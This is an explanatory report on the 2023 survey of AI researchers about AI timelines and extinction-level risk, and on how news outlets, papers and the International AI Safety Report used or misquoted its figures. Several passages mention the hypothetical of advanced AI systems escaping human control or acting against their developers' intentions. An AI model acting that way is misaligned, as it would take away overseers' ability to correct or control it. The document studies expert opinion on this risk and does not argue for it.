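# How the 2023 Survey of AI Researchers Was Used in Government Reports and Policy Arguments

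## The 2023 survey and the figures it offered to policymakers

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts sent the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI to researchers who had recently published papers on artificial intelligence (AI). The group asked them when machines would be able to do all the work that people do, whether the results would be good or bad for humanity in the long run, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The survey had 2,778 respondents and was, as far as its authors knew, the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. Journalists, officials and campaigners have since quoted its figures in arguments over how governments should treat AI.

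The researcher Katja Grace has led four editions of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions each time. People often confuse the 2023 figures with those from the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presented the 2023 results in January 2024 as a preprint, before peer review. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the reviewed version under the same title in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In the 21 months between, anyone who cited the survey had to rely on the preprint or on AI Impacts' web pages.

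The survey's timing helped it find an audience. It closed on 24 October 2023, six days before President Biden issued an executive order on AI and shortly before the British government held its AI Safety Summit. Officials needed a view on how fast the technology would improve and how badly it could go wrong. Grace and colleagues concede that no established method exists for making such judgements well. Experts' guesses are therefore one of the few sources of numbers.

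### Who answered

AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15% answered at least one question, and nearly all of those finished the survey.

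A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size, but people already alarmed about AI may have been keener to take part. To limit this bias, AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress and offered each respondent $50 or an equivalent reward. The team also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. However, seniority made little difference to the answers on risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace adds a more telling check: respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of catastrophe, 5%, as everyone else. That doesn't rule out bias, but it makes it hard to attribute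 the headline number to a committed minority.

Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 survey, according to the preprint. The journal article, which also covers the 2022 survey, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as well.

To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave most questions to a random part of the sample, so the number of answers to a question is usually far below 2,778. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, but the low counts have caused trouble for readers, who might assume that everyone else refused. For example, 655 people answered a question about extinction within a century because only about a quarter of the sample received that version. The others received one of two similar versions.

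### When machines could do all human work

Respondents estimated when human-level AI would arrive, using one of two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither date is a forecast of when people would lose their jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

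The combined forecast from 1,714 answers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date had been 2060. The date therefore moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. For FAOL, the combined forecast from 774 answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 2164 for the 50% date in the 2022 survey.

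Grace and colleagues calculated the year 2047 by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. It is not the middle respondent's answer, and it does not mean that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047.

The median respondent's forecast depended on how AI Impacts phrased the question. Half the sample, chosen at random, gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within a given number of years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the raw answers for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) found that the median respondent in the first group put the 50% point 20 years away, in 2043. The median respondent in the second group reached 50% only at 40 years, in 2063. For that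 40-year horizon, the most sceptical 15% of the second group gave a probability of 10% or less, while the least sceptical 15% gave 95% or more.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to doing so. Yet respondents put FAOL about 70 years after HLMI. The gap was wider in the earlier surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents put the two so far apart. They note that people answering the FAOL question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious.

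The gap between the two dates matters to policymakers because one falls within the careers of people now at work and the other in the next century. Readers have tended to cite the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the preprint and found that seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small and mostly academic, but the direction is clear. To avoid choosing between the dates, Adamczewski merged the two questions and reported two points on the resulting curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

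### The four questions about catastrophe

The figures on risk come from one general question and three direct ones. Every respondent received the general question, which asked them to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent then received one of the three direct questions, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (hereafter, an extinction-level outcome).

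The table summarises the answers with three statistics, which can leave very different impressions. The median is the middle answer when all the probabilities are put in order. The mean is the average, which a minority of very high answers raises. The threshold share is the percentage of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10%. The figures are from Grace and colleagues and the later journal article.

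| Question | Number answering | Median answer | Mean answer | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Direct: "future AI advances" causing an extinction-level outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Direct: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing an extinction-level outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
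| Direct: "future AI advances" causing an extinction-level outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On the first direct question, a writer could truthfully report that the median researcher put the risk at 5%, that the average answer was 16%, or that almost half of the researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance. The average is more than three times the median because most people gave low numbers and some gave very high ones. Even on the general question, where the numbers are lowest, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance.

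Both versions of the paper define the threshold shares for the direct questions inconsistently. In the body text, they are the shares of people who answered "greater than 10%", but in the abstracts and charts they are the shares who answered 10% or higher. The second definition must be right, because the median answer to the question about loss of control was exactly 10%, which would be impossible if 51% of the people asked had answered above 10%.

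The wording of the questions affected the answers somewhat, and not always logically. The highest figures in the table are for the question with the narrowest cause, which asked about an extinction-level outcome caused by human inability to control AI. That is one of the ways AI advances might cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than AI advances causing one in any way, but it drew higher answers, as it had in the 2022 survey. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Adding a limit of 100 years lowered the mean by less than two points and did not change the median.

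None of the four questions is about literal extinction alone. Grace wrote in the FAQ that AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to include events that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% was for everyone dying and how much was for permanent disempowerment. Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part, because some respondents' comments described other dangers, and accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading shorthand for the results.

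The figures do not show that researchers became more alarmed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On the general question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The medians for the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years did not change. The main improvement in 2023 was the larger number of responses to these two questions, which only 149 and 162 people had answered in 2022.

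### Results that suited other arguments

The survey also included figures that could have reassured the public. On the general question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and the mean probability given to an extremely good outcome was 23%, well over twice the figure for an extremely bad one. But nearly half of that 68% put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of those who leaned pessimistic put at least a 5% chance on an extremely good one.

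Respondents agreed more about research. Of the 1,329 people asked, 70% said society should give AI safety research higher priority than it did, up from 49% in 2016. This is the closest the survey came to a policy recommendation with majority support, though a mild one, since it commits nobody to any law or limit. AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, a definition wide enough to include research on making AI systems easier to understand and, for half of the respondents, work on bias.

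The researchers were split on whether AI progress should slow down. AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), lists 675 answers to a question about which pace of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. (Adding the rounded numbers in the journal article gives 39% for faster progress.) Only 5% chose much slower progress, while 16% chose much faster. These results give little support to campaigners for a pause, and not much more to opponents of regulation, because the question covered the speed of progress but not the means of changing it.

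Of the 671 respondents asked how far concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. This is compatible with the extinction figures, since a researcher can think that the public worries about the wrong things and still see a one-in-twenty chance of disaster.

The largest majorities in the survey concerned more immediate dangers. AI Impacts listed eleven scenarios and asked 1,345 people how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Some 86% said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%, followed at 73% each by dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and by authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios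 by extreme concern, the second lowest was that powerful AI systems with the wrong goals would reduce the role of humans in decisions. A government could therefore use the survey to justify starting with deepfakes at least as well as to justify starting with loss of control. Advocates of transparency rules could also cite it, since 61% of the 912 people asked thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

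Some of these results were more prominent than others. AI Impacts highlighted six findings when it announced the survey, among them the earlier dates, the median of 5% or more for extinction or a similar outcome, the mixture of hope and dread, and the 70% who wanted more priority for safety research. It listed the questions about pace and misunderstandings as further topics in the paper but did not give the answers. The preprint's abstract mentions the disagreement over pace, but the journal's abstract omits it, and neither includes the 55% figure. An official who read only the summary would have seen the risk figures and the call for safety research.

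Grace and colleagues warned that the survey's predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", because the respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. Respondents disagreed widely, and small changes in a question changed their answers. Grace and colleagues took both as signs that these experts were not accurate forecasters across the range of questions. They still thought AI researchers were among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

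Grace has since been more specific about how a government might use such guesses. In the FAQ, Grace argues that the survey disproves the common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried about catastrophe, however poor the individual estimates. Policy also rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. But Grace would treat the numbers as rough estimates, and would often prefer urgent, more dedicated analysis of the dangers over action based on the exact percentages.

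## How survey answers became quotable sentences

To sum up the 2023 survey in one sentence, a writer has to pick a question and a statistic. If the statistic is the share of respondents whose answers met a threshold, the writer also has to pick the threshold. For a forecast, the writer has to choose between HLMI and FAOL. The sentence usually also includes a number of researchers, and there are several to choose from. Writers can make all these choices honestly and still give readers very different ideas of what AI researchers think.

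### Ten answers, five true sentences

Suppose ten researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause an extinction-level outcome, and their answers, in per cent, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 80. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.8%. Six of the ten gave 5% or more, and four gave 10% or more. All of these statements are true of the same ten answers.

| Sentence | Likely impression |
|---|---|
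| The median researcher puts the risk at 5%. | The danger is real but small. |
| Researchers put the risk at 13.8% on average. | A typical researcher sees about a one-in-seven chance of disaster. |
| 60% of researchers put the risk at 5% or more. | Most of the field is worried. |
| 40% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. | A large minority is very worried. |
| 60% of researchers put the risk below 10%. | Most of the field is fairly calm. |

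Without the one researcher who answered 80%, the mean would fall to 6.4%, while the median would stay at 5%. Eight of the ten people gave a number below the mean, so it is a poor guide to what a typical researcher believes. But the median doesn't reflect how high the top answers are, and would still be 5% if the four most worried people had all answered 100%. The mean is useful for giving every expert's estimate equal weight, and the median for finding where the middle of the field stands.

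Small differences in wording also matter. Four people gave an answer of at least 10%, but only two gave an answer of more than 10%. "60% of researchers say there is a 5% chance" would be false, because only two people said 5%.

The real answers were spread out in much the same way. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points on the direct question about "future AI advances" and 29 on the question about loss of control.

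The choice of threshold matters just as much. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but only 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. A writer can therefore say "most AI researchers" at the 5% threshold, but to say it at 10% they would have to use the question about loss of control, where 51% gave at least a 10% chance.

People quoting the survey have an even wider choice of forecasts, from a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 to a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. When the respondents answered, the first date was just over three years away and the second was 93 years away.

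### What AI Impacts announced and what the press kept

AI Impacts had to make these choices too. Its press release of 4 January 2024 gave a median of 5% and a mean of about one in six, which match the results for the direct question about "future AI advances". In its blog post announcing the results, AI Impacts gave the median but not the mean, and wrote that a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more. That wording is loose because it covers four questions. For this risk, the preprint's abstract gives only the shares of participants whose answers reached certain thresholds, including the 37.8% to 51.4% who gave at least a 10% chance.

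Headlines in early January were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One was Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Press coverage largely omitted the mean. The Gizmodo article, the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) and the trade newsletter IT Brew's *Researchers guess likelihood of your AI nightmares coming true* reported neither the mean nor the FAOL forecast.

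The articles were often more balanced than their headlines. Gizmodo reported that most respondents were optimistic, that they were split over the pace of progress, and that concern about misinformation was widespread. It also quoted the paper's warning about the reliability of such predictions. The Washington Examiner stated that its figure applied only if AI became more intelligent than humans, a condition that many shorter versions left out.

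Reporters disagreed about whether 5% was a lot. IT Brew opened with "Phew" and asked Katja Grace whether the figure was good or bad news. "I think it's totally bad news," Grace replied. The AI Daily Brief newsletter's *Majority of AI Researchers Say 5% Chance of Human Extinction* (2024) noted on the day of the release that some outlets seemed to find the result terrifying while others treated it as a reason to calm down. It also reproduced a social media post that used the mean instead, saying that the "average AI researcher" saw a 16% chance of extinction and comparing this to Russian roulette.

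Grace, however, called a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" "much more telling than the exact percentage risk", in remarks to *New Scientist* that the Washington Examiner reprinted. The share of respondents who put the risk at 5% or more fits that view best, because it counts the people who did not dismiss the danger and is not an estimate of its exact size. The Washington Examiner used this figure, and TIME (2024) was still using it in September, keeping the words "at least".

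### How the sentences went wrong

Some writers made claims that were false whichever question or statistic they relied on. The most basic mistake was to confuse a probability with a share of people. VentureBeat correctly reported that the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task could reach 10% in three years. Gixtools' short news digest, *AI pros are increasingly uneasy about the technology*, turned this into "10% fear machines could surpass human capability in all tasks within three years", and turned the 50% chance by 2047 into 50% of researchers. Decrypt, a technology news site, made the same mistake with the risk figure, reporting a median probability of 5% as about 5% of researchers. This makes a typical answer look like a fringe view.

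A subtler mistake was to drop "at least". The 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more include everyone who gave 10%, 25% or 80%. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) had the right wording in its headline but reported that almost 58% of respondents "said there's a 5% chance". The AI Daily Brief gave the figure as "approximately" 5%. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed a 5% chance to "over 1,500" researchers. Since 38% of respondents gave 10% or more, nearly two-thirds of the people these outlets credited with a 5% estimate had given at least twice that.

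Writers also mixed up different kinds of average. IT Brew called 5% the experts' "average estimate". The phrase is defensible, since "average" can mean typical in everyday English, but a reader who takes it to mean the arithmetic average will think that figure was 5% when it was 16%. The post about Russian roulette had the opposite problem, because 16% was the arithmetic average but a typical researcher gave a much lower number.

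In other cases the number was right but belonged to a different question. Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the median answer to the question about loss of control was 10%. It also reported that about half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, but the survey's figure was for those who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The Washington Examiner took HLMI, which covers every task that human workers do, to mean the 39 sample tasks on the questionnaire, and reported a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on all of them by 2047. This contradicts the respondents' combined forecast for one of those tasks, solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, which was 27 years, or about 2050. The newspaper also listed wiring a new house among the tasks likely within a decade, though the forecast for it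 was 17 years.

Most of these slips in the early coverage understated the worry in researchers' answers. The common shortening to "extinction" overstated it, because the direct questions also covered permanent disempowerment.

### Errors in the research literature

Some academic writers also repeated the survey's figures without citing the survey. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) wrote that a 2023 survey had found a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. That was the mean answer of the 655 people who received the version of the direct question with a time limit. Grey and Segerie left out that question's median of 5%, the other versions of the question, and the fact that it covered disempowerment as well as extinction. They cited Wikipedia, the campaign group PauseAI and another paper instead of the survey.

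They used 14.4%, the lowest of the means for the three direct questions. The sentence was still misleading because it left out the median and led into a list of individual estimates, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen. These estimates are public statements by well-known people, but a reader could easily take them for survey answers.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the preprint of the 2023 survey but gives a date that doesn't match it. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) The paper reports Field's own survey of 111 AI experts and describes the AI Impacts survey as the largest earlier one. Field writes that, when asked when AI would exceed human performance, "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026".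 The preprint's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047.

The year 2061 comes from the 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* lists it as the 2016 forecast, then 45 years away, next to a new forecast of 2059. The preprint also lists 2061 as the 2016 result. Even for 2016, it was the combined forecast, not the median expert's answer. The second half of Field's sentence repeats the confusion between chances and people. Its year, 2026, also doesn't match the date for a 10% chance in either of the next two surveys, which was 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023.

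Field next says that roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. That is close to the 38% from 2023 and well below the 48% from 2022, so the paragraph seems to combine a forecast from 2016 with a risk figure from 2023. A reader would conclude that the researchers expected human-level AI to arrive 14 years later than the 2023 forecast. A few lines later, Field warns that rapid progress may have invalidated results from only a few years ago.

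### How many researchers to name

The survey's total of 2,778 respondents is the number writers most like to quote, although none of the risk figures comes from that many people. In a typical case, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) attributes to "a survey of 2,778 researchers" the finding that 37.8% to 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. The lower figure comes from the 2,704 people who answered the general question and the higher one from the 661 who answered the question about loss of control. Giving results from different questions as a range also makes the spread look like a margin of error.

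The mistake is easy to make because the preprint's abstract gives the total and the range but not the number of people behind each figure. It does little to distort the percentages, because the smaller groups were random samples of the whole, but results from a smaller group are less precise. For a share near 50%, the usual margin of error is about four percentage points with 661 answers and two with 2,778.

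Critics have wrongly concluded that only a handful of people answered the questions about extinction. AI Impacts replied in its FAQ that it asked everyone who completed the survey two questions that covered outcomes similar to extinction, a general one and one of three direct ones. About 97% of all respondents answered the general question, and 95% answered a direct one.

AI Impacts also argues that readers can combine the answers to the three direct questions, up to a point. Anyone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe within 100 years must see at least a 5% chance over all time, and anyone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe through loss of control must see at least that chance from AI in general. The answers to the narrower questions therefore set a minimum for the broader one, and AI Impacts concludes that the median across thousands of researchers is at least 5%. This assumes that people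 would have answered the broader question consistently. The higher answers to the question about loss of control give some reason to doubt that, but the assumption matters little because the median was 5% or more on every version.

AI Impacts also considered what would happen if the people who dropped out were the least worried. About 5% of respondents did not finish the survey, and about 5% of those who finished may have skipped the direct question. AI Impacts says the medians would still be 5% even if all of these people would have given the lowest answers, because so many answers are at or near 5%.

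The reply justifies a sentence such as "in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome". It does not justify similar sentences about the means or the shares of respondents who gave a chance above 10%, which differ from one question to the next. A writer who uses one of these figures should give the number of people who answered that question.

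### Tracing a quoted figure

A reader who meets one of these figures can usually trace it in a few minutes. The number of respondents is the quickest clue to the year. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 survey, gives 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023. The reader can then check whether the percentage is a probability or a share of people. If it is a share, the sentence should also include a threshold, and a missing threshold suggests a mistake. Finally, the reader can look for the number on that year's results page. For 2023, AI Impacts lists the full wording of the main questions, usually with the number of answers, and gives both the median and the mean for the questions about catastrophe.

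Readers can trace some figures to their source almost from the number alone, but other figures match more than one result. The table lists the figures from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys that are easiest to confuse.

| Quoted figure | Survey | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2061 | 2016 | 50% chance of HLMI |
| 2059 or 2060 | 2022 | 50% chance of HLMI; AI Impacts first published 2059 and later corrected it |
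| 2047 | 2023 | 50% chance of HLMI |
| 14.4% | 2023 | Mean, extinction-level outcome within 100 years |
| 15.7% or 16.2% | 2022 or 2023 | Mean, extinction-level outcome from AI advances, with no time limit |
| 20.5% or 19.4% | 2022 or 2023 | Mean, extinction-level outcome from loss of control |
| 48% | 2022 | Share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% |
| 48% | 2023 | Share of optimists giving an extremely bad outcome at least 5% |
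| 38% | 2023 | Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10%, or share preferring faster progress |
| 5% | 2016, 2022 or 2023 | Median, extremely bad outcome |

The most famous figure, the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome, is the hardest to date because it was the same in all three surveys. Readers can tell which survey a quoted "5%" comes from only if it appears with the number of respondents or a link.

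*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, quotes the 2023 survey's direct question about "future AI advances" in full and gives its median, its mean and the number of people who answered, so readers don't have to look them up. Readers need these details to compare the survey's result with the audience's mean before the event, which was 50.5%. The study also gives the wording of the Harvard question, which contained an extra phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded". It lists that phrase as one possible reason for the gap between the two results, along with an audience that had chosen to attend, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI.

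## The survey in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing governments have to a shared scientific assessment of AI. The interim edition and the first full edition both cite the 2023 survey in their sections on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Neither section gives a percentage or a date from the survey, so the report's use of it is harder to trace than a headline's.

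### Who commissions and writes the report

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present, together with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) provides much of the secretariat.

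Three editions have followed, each shortly before an international summit. The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May with 75 contributors. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January with 96. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February with guidance from more than 100 experts.

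One group writes the report, and a separate Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on it. For the interim report, 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated the panel. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added a member for the 2025 edition. The British government agreed that the scientists should have complete independence, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the content of both editions. Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and the writers summarise evidence without recommending policies.

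A survey of researchers falls within that task. Bengio described the work, in his foreword to the interim report, as an analysis of the scientific literature and of expert opinion. The writers promised to cite only high-quality sources, but they did not require peer review, which the survey had not yet passed when the first two editions appeared. Their criteria for quality included a clear account of a study's methods and limitations, and influence among scientists. By citing the preprint, they implied that it met their standard.

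### A citation about timing

The survey is reference 488 in Bengio's interim report, which cites it in the section on loss of control. The report says that Alan Turing and other early computer scientists worried about losing control of machines, and then explains why the concern has grown. Part of the reason is that "a subset of researchers now believe" that sufficiently advanced AI agents (systems that plan and pursue goals with little or no human oversight) could arrive sooner than previously thought. The report cites three sources for this, including the survey and a written statement that Bengio submitted to a US Senate forum on AI in 2023.

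The January 2025 edition kept the claim with small changes. "A subset of researchers" became "some researchers", and the agents became "highly capable AI systems". The survey is reference 588 and Bengio's Senate statement is reference 587. The chapter on future capabilities also cites the remaining source, reference 190, to support the view that developers could reach broadly human-level AI by training systems with ever more computing power and data.

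The survey supports the claim and would have supported a stronger one, because the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI date since the 2022 survey was in the forecast of the whole sample, not just a subset of it. The January 2025 wording also fits the survey better, because HLMI need not take the form of agents. Readers who checked the reference would also find the much later forecast for FAOL.

The International AI Safety Report cited the survey for its forecasts but not for its results on risk. This is surprising in a section on loss of control, because one of the survey's questions was directly about that risk. Its median answer was 10%, the highest of the four risk questions.

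The question does not perfectly match the section, however. Both editions note that a loss of control need not be catastrophic, and compare it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse. The survey asked only about the worst result, so policymakers could not have learned from it how likely researchers considered a loss of control in general. The question also set no time limit, while the January 2025 edition is mostly concerned with the next several years.

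### The chapters on progress and jobs

The survey does not appear in the chapters on future capabilities, where a forecast of human-level AI would fit most naturally. The January 2025 edition instead describes three possible speeds of progress (slow, rapid and extremely rapid) and states that expert opinion and the available evidence support each of them. The numbers there mostly describe inputs to AI systems. For example, the computing power used to train the leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, developers would be training models by the end of 2026 with roughly 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023.

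These trends are easier to measure than opinions about the future, but they do not show how capable the resulting systems will be. The interim report acknowledged that there is no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress.

The chapter gives no probability of extremely rapid progress, which matters because its assessment of loss of control depends on speed. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report concluded that if progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out AI systems becoming capable enough to escape human control within several years, but that this was unlikely if progress was slower. A minister would want to know how likely extremely rapid progress was, and the survey offered one rough answer, since its combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

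The labour market chapters of both editions also omit the survey, although both of its main forecasts were about human work. They rely mainly on economists instead. The interim report noted some support among AI researchers for the possibility that AI would soon match human experts at almost any cognitive task, but added that economists regarded a dramatic fall in the demand for labour as a relatively fringe scenario. The January 2025 report described a clearer split, with some economists considering widespread automation and falling wages possible within ten years and others not expecting any sudden change.

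A good reason to prefer economists on this question is that the survey's dates are for when automation becomes feasible, while the effect on jobs depends heavily on adoption. The January 2025 edition includes an estimate that businesses would save money by automating only 23% of the visual tasks that computer vision could take over. A date for full automation of labor (FAOL) would have given readers an estimate of when the last occupation could be automated, but little information about what would happen to wages before then.

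The International AI Safety Report did cite other surveys. The interim report described a survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in seven OECD countries, in which about 80% of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. The January 2025 edition cited a survey of more than 15,000 workers in 16 countries, 55% of whom used generative AI at work at least once a week. Unlike the AI researchers, who were guessing about events that might be decades away, these workers were reporting their own experience.

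### Words and signatures in place of percentages

Both editions divide expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control into three camps, without saying how large each camp is. The table compares the two editions' wording on the points where the survey could have supplied a figure.

| Subject | Bengio's interim report, May 2024 | Bengio's first full edition, January 2025 | Closest result in the 2023 survey |
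|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | A subset of researchers expect it sooner than before | Some researchers expect it sooner than before | 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, previously 2060 |
| Likelihood of loss of control | Implausible, likely, or a low-likelihood risk with high severity | Implausible, likely, or a modest-likelihood risk with high severity | Median of 10% for an extinction-level outcome from loss of control |
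| Concern about extinction | Several hundred researchers signed a statement | Several hundred researchers and developers signed a statement | Medians of 5% to 10%, depending on the question |

The three camps accurately describe a field as divided as the survey's respondents were, but listing them gives each equal weight. A reader cannot tell whether the experts who think loss of control likely, or those who find it implausible, are a handful of people or half the profession. The survey's median of 10% suggests that the typical respondent was closest to the middle camp. Between its two editions, the report changed the likelihood it attributes to that camp from "low" to "modest". It does not explain the change, and nothing connects the new wording to the survey.

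To show concern about extinction, the International AI Safety Report cites the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published in 2023. The report quotes the main clause, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but omits the rest of the sentence, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The description of the statement also changed. The interim report noted that several hundred AI researchers had signed it but that it did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The January 2025 report dropped this caution and said that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign. It added that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many signatories probably did have loss of control in mind, but the sentence they signed does not show this.

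A signed statement has some advantages over an anonymous survey. Readers can look up who signed, and can see that the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a warning about their own product, which a survey median cannot show. But a list of signatures does not show how many people read the statement and disagreed. The survey counted people who were less concerned as well. Of the 1,321 people who answered the direct question about "future AI advances", about 620 gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, and the other 700 or so gave a lower figure.

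The statement also contains no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both have signed it. It expresses a view about what governments should treat as a priority. The International AI Safety Report avoids policy recommendations, yet it quoted this sentence, which comes close to being one, and left out a survey result that was only an estimate.

### Possible reasons for leaving the figures out

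Neither section on loss of control explicitly says why the survey's percentages were omitted. The closest is a remark in the interim report that expert opinion "cannot replace research", a point it makes twice within two paragraphs. The report adds elsewhere that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI are too immature for good quantitative analysis. It is reasonable to infer that the percentages were left out for these reasons.

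The loss-of-control section of the January 2025 edition omits the remark about research but reflects the same preference. Its list of the most desirable evidence leaves out a better survey of experts and includes more tests of AI systems, closer study of cases in which systems act against their developers' intentions, and more realistic mathematical models.

This preference does not fully explain the omission. In the same sentence, the interim report says that expert opinion can offer guidance where research is limited, and it describes research on loss of control as limited. A later chapter lists forecasting and Delphi studies, which combine the forecasts of groups of experts, among the methods for assessing risk. The report also says that estimates too uncertain to rely on may still be useful in important decisions. On those principles, the survey's median could have been included with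 a warning about its reliability.

The February 2026 edition makes it even less likely that Bengio and colleagues object to forecasts in general. In the foreword, Bengio says the team used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, to present "more specific scenarios and forecasts". This was meant to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. Bengio and colleagues also limited the chapter on future capabilities to the period up to 2030. That horizon is more useful to a government than 2047 or 2116, the years in which the survey's combined forecasts reached 50%, but it excludes both. In the executive summary, they still describe a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible.

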